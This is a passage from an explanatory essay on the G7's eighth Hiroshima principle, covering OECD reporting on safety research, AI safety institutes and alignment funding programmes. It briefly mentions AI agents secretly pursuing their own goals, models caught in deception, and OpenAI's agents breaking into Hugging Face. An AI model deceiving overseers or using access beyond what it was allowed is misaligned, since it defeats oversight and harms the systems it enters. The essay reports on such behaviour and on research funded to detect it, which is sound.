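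Alignment has no box either, and Version 1 did not name it. A developer would have put it under safety then, as now. "Safety" may therefore refer to research on whether a model would deceive its developers, a filter against abusive language, or both.

Version 2.0 is also less closely tied to the second half of principle eight, on investment in effective mitigation measures. The OECD asks in detail which safeguards a company uses, but no longer asks separately about investment in tools for mitigating risks. Question 29 is less closely tied to the principle too. Its examples include AI adoption and productivity, so a company could tick the box for a study of how much time its product saves office workers. In version 1, such work belonged under a separate question on the benefits of AI.

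Next to question 28 is a "Tools used / Metrics used" field, where organizations are asked to name tools or metrics, preferably from an OECD catalogue. Naming a metric is useful, but it doesn't provide the quantitative measure that Bogen and colleagues wanted, because a reader would also need the result.

### The second round, in 2026

Organizations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, and the OECD published them on 2 October. Four more followed in November. French organizations, which had submitted none in 2025, were the largest group with nine of the 31, probably partly because of France's G7 presidency and the launch in Paris. Japan had seven and the United States six.

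Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported again, and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, reported for the first time. Google probably reported again too, because one American entry on the OECD's list has no name, and neither does the entry in the 2025 list that must be Google's. If so, 16 of the 25 organizations that reported in 2025 have reported again. Meta and xAI have not reported in either year.

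At the launch in May, the OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organizations had pledged to complete the new form, but by the end of November only about 20 of them had a report on the site. Amazon, SoftBank and the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks had pledged and had reported in 2025, but had not yet filed again. The French developer Mistral AI had pledged but had never reported. The missing reports may just be late. The OECD had first asked for reports by 1 September, but those that arrive by 15 January 2027 will still inform its next full analysis, according to its *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November 2026.

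Participation has grown, but principle eight hardly applies to many of the new participants. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, may have sensible things to report about how it uses AI, but the G7 wrote the principle for developers of the most advanced systems. Only about five of the 31 organizations are plainly in or near that group. The OECD recommends question 28 for developers of models and applications, so deployers can reasonably skip it. Percentages across all 31 reports are therefore a poor guide to safety research at the leading companies, and it would be better to read those few companies' reports individually.

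The OECD has begun to publish results by theme, starting with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (1 December 2026), 26 of the 31 organizations build or deploy agents, and 20 of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks. Eight assess the whole system around an agent, including the tools and data it can reach, and not only the model. These counts show that tick-boxes and descriptions can yield useful information together. A similar count for question 28 would be less informative, because nearly every developer will presumably tick "Safety".

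With two rounds complete, a reader can also, in principle, compare a company's 2025 and 2026 reports, but the new wording makes this harder. If a company described its research on bias in 2025 and ticked "Data quality and representativeness" in 2026 without adding a description, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had ended the research, narrowed it or just filled in a different form.

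## How does the principle relate to AI safety institutes and alignment funding?

The eighth principle does not create a fund or name any AI safety institute. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI and do or fund research on its risks. No country had opened one when the G7 published the principle on 30 October 2023. Britain and the United States presented theirs later that week, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

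Britain's AI safety institute and the Hiroshima principles came too close together for either to have done much to cause the other. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute four days before the principles came out. The institute grew out of a taskforce to which the government had given £100m in April 2023, before the G7's leaders met in Hiroshima.

The G7's call for "collaborating on" research links the principle to the institutes. An institute is an obvious partner for a developer, but so is a university or another company, and the G7 expressed no preference.

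### The institutes and their network

Japan opened an AI safety institute in February 2024, Canada in November 2024 and France early in 2025. Britain and the United States have since dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, an anonymous online overview, dates the American change to June 2025.

| G7 member | Body | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Tests models, does its own research and funds outside research |
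| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests models, mainly for national security risks, and works on standards |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Writes guidance on how to evaluate AI |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Funds and carries out research |
| France | INESIA | Coordinates the state bodies that evaluate AI |
| European Union | AI Office | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |

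These bodies belong to an international network founded in 2024, which also includes Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Germany and Italy are not separate members. The network has also dropped "safety" from its name. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members met again in Seoul in 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute (2026) announced a joint document on best practice in July. In October 2026, the G7's digital ministers looked to the network for further work.

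The network's new name describes a narrower job than principle eight does. Measuring a risk does not reduce it, and belongs mostly under action 1, on testing. But the G7 asked for investment in "effective" mitigation measures, and nobody can tell whether a measure is effective without a good way to test it. So the network's work is useful to a developer that takes the principle seriously, even though the network itself produces few new safeguards.

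### Who does which research?

Developers study their own unreleased models, while institutes test some of those models before or after release and fund research that companies might not do. OpenAI described a similar division in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (February 2026). It argued that developers are best placed to do work that requires the newest models and a great deal of compute, while outsiders can pursue theoretical ideas that don't fit any company's plans. If today's methods stop working on more capable systems, the field will need research that doesn't depend on them.

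The argument is sensible but also rather convenient for OpenAI, since it leaves companies with the research that outsiders would find hardest to check. An institute can do some of that checking. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and, according to its *The Alignment Project*, "priority access to top models".

The OECD asks about contact with institutes in three questions of version 2.0 of its Reporting Framework. Question 2 covers whether any institute from the network takes part in finding risks, for example in outside red-teaming. Question 6 covers partners for mitigation measures, and question 16 covers sharing evaluation results.

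Only question 2 covers AI safety institutes separately. Question 6 groups them in one row with regulators and other public bodies. Question 16 puts them in one box with civil society and universities, so a company that works with one professor and no institute could tick it. None of these three questions covers research funding. Question 4 mentions grants as one way to reward people who disclose risks, and question 28 gives research funding in general as an example. A reader of the reports could therefore learn that an institute had tested a company's model, but not whether the company had funded that institute's research programme.

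### The money

The AI Safety Fund is the oldest of the main programmes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, announced the fund on 25 October 2023 (OpenAI, *Frontier Model Forum updates*, 2023). The four companies, the McGovern and Packard foundations, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn together gave more than $10m, mainly for new ways to test models for dangerous capabilities. The Forum's announcement, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, does not break down the total by donor.

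The fund has since paid out two rounds of grants. The Frontier Model Forum announced the second in December 2025, in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. In that round, 11 recipients chosen from over 100 proposals shared more than $5m. Apollo Research, for example, received a grant to work on monitors that could catch an AI agent secretly pursuing its own goals. The Forum still gives the fund's size as "$10 million+" and plans to spend what remains on narrowly defined projects.

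The UK institute's Alignment Project deals more directly with alignment research. UKTN's *OpenAI and Microsoft pledge millions to fund UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that the project started in July 2025 with support from Anthropic. In February 2026 OpenAI added $7.5m (about £5.6m) and Microsoft also joined, bringing the total to more than £27m. The coalition also includes Amazon's cloud business, the Canadian and Australian governments' institutes, British research agencies and several philanthropies. The first round funded about 60 projects in eight countries, at £50,000 to £1m each, in fields ranging from cryptography to cognitive science.

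The programme's future is less clear. GovConExec, an American trade publication, reported in February that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. But the UK AI Security Institute now says applications are closed and it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

In Canada, the funding is purely public. The government set aside C$50m over five years for its AI safety institute in the April 2024 budget, several months before the institute opened.

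Philanthropy has grown much faster than any of these. Coefficient Giving, a funder backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351m in 2025. It expects to pass $1bn in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352m in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

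Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160m, went to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist of the UK institute. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108m as a base and says the other $52m depends on hiring and on how much compute the work needs. The grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's first round.

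The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, may become comparable. In March 2026 it pledged $1bn in grants within a year (Beaty 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, Associated Press). Only part of that is for safety research. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's work on "AI resilience", wrote later in 2026 that the foundation was finalizing more than $130m in grants. According to his *Resilience in the age of AI*, the programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people, and the safety of the models themselves.

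Anthropic committed a 5% stake to a "public benefit fund" in October 2026. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) mentions the labour market as a possible focus for the fund, so it is too early to count any of the stake as safety funding.

### How large is this beside the companies' own spending?

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220bn of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205bn, Microsoft about $170bn and Meta up to $145bn. That comes to roughly $740bn, or $84m an hour. At that rate the four companies would spend the equivalent of each programme in the following times:

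| Programme | Amount | Time to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, since 2023 | $10m | 7 minutes |
| Alignment Project, first round | $36m | 26 minutes |
| OpenAI Foundation, resilience grants being finalized | $130m | 1½ hours |
| Coefficient Giving, expected for 2026 | $1bn | 12 hours |

The contrast is striking but only a rough guide to whether anyone neglects safety. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power equipment, and at Amazon also for warehouses. Much of the computing capacity serves ordinary cloud customers, and some runs safety experiments. The table leaves out those experiments and the companies' other internal spending on safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the four companies because they rent much of their capacity. The $740bn is for one year, while some of the grants last several.

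A mathematician who studies alignment may need only a salary and a modest amount of compute, so alignment research could be well funded at a tiny fraction of what data centres cost. Coefficient Giving says that its main constraint is its staff's time, not money. A better comparison would be between each company's spending on safety research and its spending on research that makes models more capable, but developers don't publish those figures.

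### Did the principle cause any of this funding?

The AI Safety Fund was announced five days before the final principles. Principle eight could still have influenced it, since the European Commission had published the wording on 13 October, but the Frontier Model Forum did not mention the G7 and gave a different reason for the fund. Its members had promised at the White House that July to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems, and the Forum called the fund an important part of keeping that promise. Information Age's *$10m AI Safety Fund launched by GenAI consortium* also placed the announcement in the lead-up to the Bletchley summit.

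The later funders did not credit the Hiroshima texts either. OpenAI said it gave to the Alignment Project because independent ideas are needed as AI becomes more capable. Coefficient Giving cited faster progress in AI and a wave of new donations that it wants the field to be ready for. Zaremba pointed to the history of fire and electricity, which became safe only after societies created codes, testing bodies and fire departments.

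Someone who thinks the principle mattered could reply that a norm can influence people who don't cite it. Once governments and developers have agreed that safety research is part of a developer's job, a government institute's request for money no longer looks strange. Some evidence supports this. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all support the Alignment Project, and all four reported to the OECD. A company that funds outside researchers can include the grants in its answer on research, and OpenAI mentioned its grants and fellowships there. Canada, which held the G7 presidency in 2025, joined the Alignment Project through its institute.

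This evidence is weak because the same companies had already made a similar promise in the White House commitments. If those commitments led to both principle eight and the companies' grants, we would see both even if the principle had no effect. A company's report also doesn't show why it gave the money.

The case that the funding would have come anyway is stronger. The biggest increases came from a philanthropic funder, whereas the G7 was addressing developers of advanced AI. They came in 2025 and 2026, when AI was improving quickly and the G7 was saying less about research on risks. The AI Safety Fund, the developers' joint fund and the programme closest to the principle in date and purpose, is still about the size it was at launch. Developers would probably have added to it if the principle had put much pressure on them. At most, the principle may have made some of the company contributions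 a little easier to obtain.

### Does company money compromise outside research?

Companies can influence the research they pay for without falsifying anything, because they choose which questions get money, and a researcher who hopes for a second grant may avoid the most awkward ones. In August 2026, the developer Thinking Machines Lab offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its own product, Tinker, to work on models whose weights anyone can download. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) leaves the choice of project open within that area. The credits can help researchers retrain such models, but are of little use for investigating how a company makes decisions.

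Fellowships tie outside researchers more closely to AI developers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes programmes at several developers that give outside researchers money, mentors and compute. Participants in one of these programmes usually publish their work, which helps. But a young researcher who has a mentor at a company, and perhaps hopes to work there, may find it harder to criticise that company than a tenured academic would.

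Funders can limit these problems in several ways. In the Alignment Project, donors pool their money and the UK institute selects projects with an expert advisory board. OpenAI says its contribution does not influence the selection and only increases the number of approved projects that can go ahead. OpenAI supplies about a fifth of the total, so the programme could survive without its money. Funders can also give researchers a right to publish. When OpenAI gave $2m in November 2026 to a research network on AI and children, the teams kept control of their conclusions and agreed to publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026).

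The AI Safety Fund is no longer managed independently, which was one of its safeguards. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran it at first, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over, so an industry body now manages grants for research on its own members' products. The grant to Apollo, which is known for catching models in deception, suggests that the Forum does not avoid uncomfortable subjects, but one grant is weak evidence.

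Public institutes have a related weakness in their dependence on developers. The UK institute needs developers' cooperation for early access to their models, and some of the same developers now help pay for its grants. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported the February contributions "amid questions over digital sovereignty". A government could remove these doubts by paying the companies' share itself. Replacing OpenAI's part would cost £5.6m.

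Philanthropic money is less closely tied to AI companies, though that may soon change. Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face, had received $36m from Coefficient Giving the previous November, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Coefficient was therefore paying for much of the expertise behind the inquiry into OpenAI. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the market value of AI companies.

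Stan's concern is reasonable, particularly for donors who keep their shares, because a damaging finding could reduce their wealth. It is weaker for donors who sell their shares and put the money into a foundation with its own staff. The OpenAI Foundation is the hardest case, since it controls OpenAI and also plans to support "independent testing and evaluations" of AI models. A group that used that money to test OpenAI's models would be working for the owner of the product. It would need at least a fixed grant that the foundation could not withdraw over a bad result, and the right to publish without the foundation's permission.
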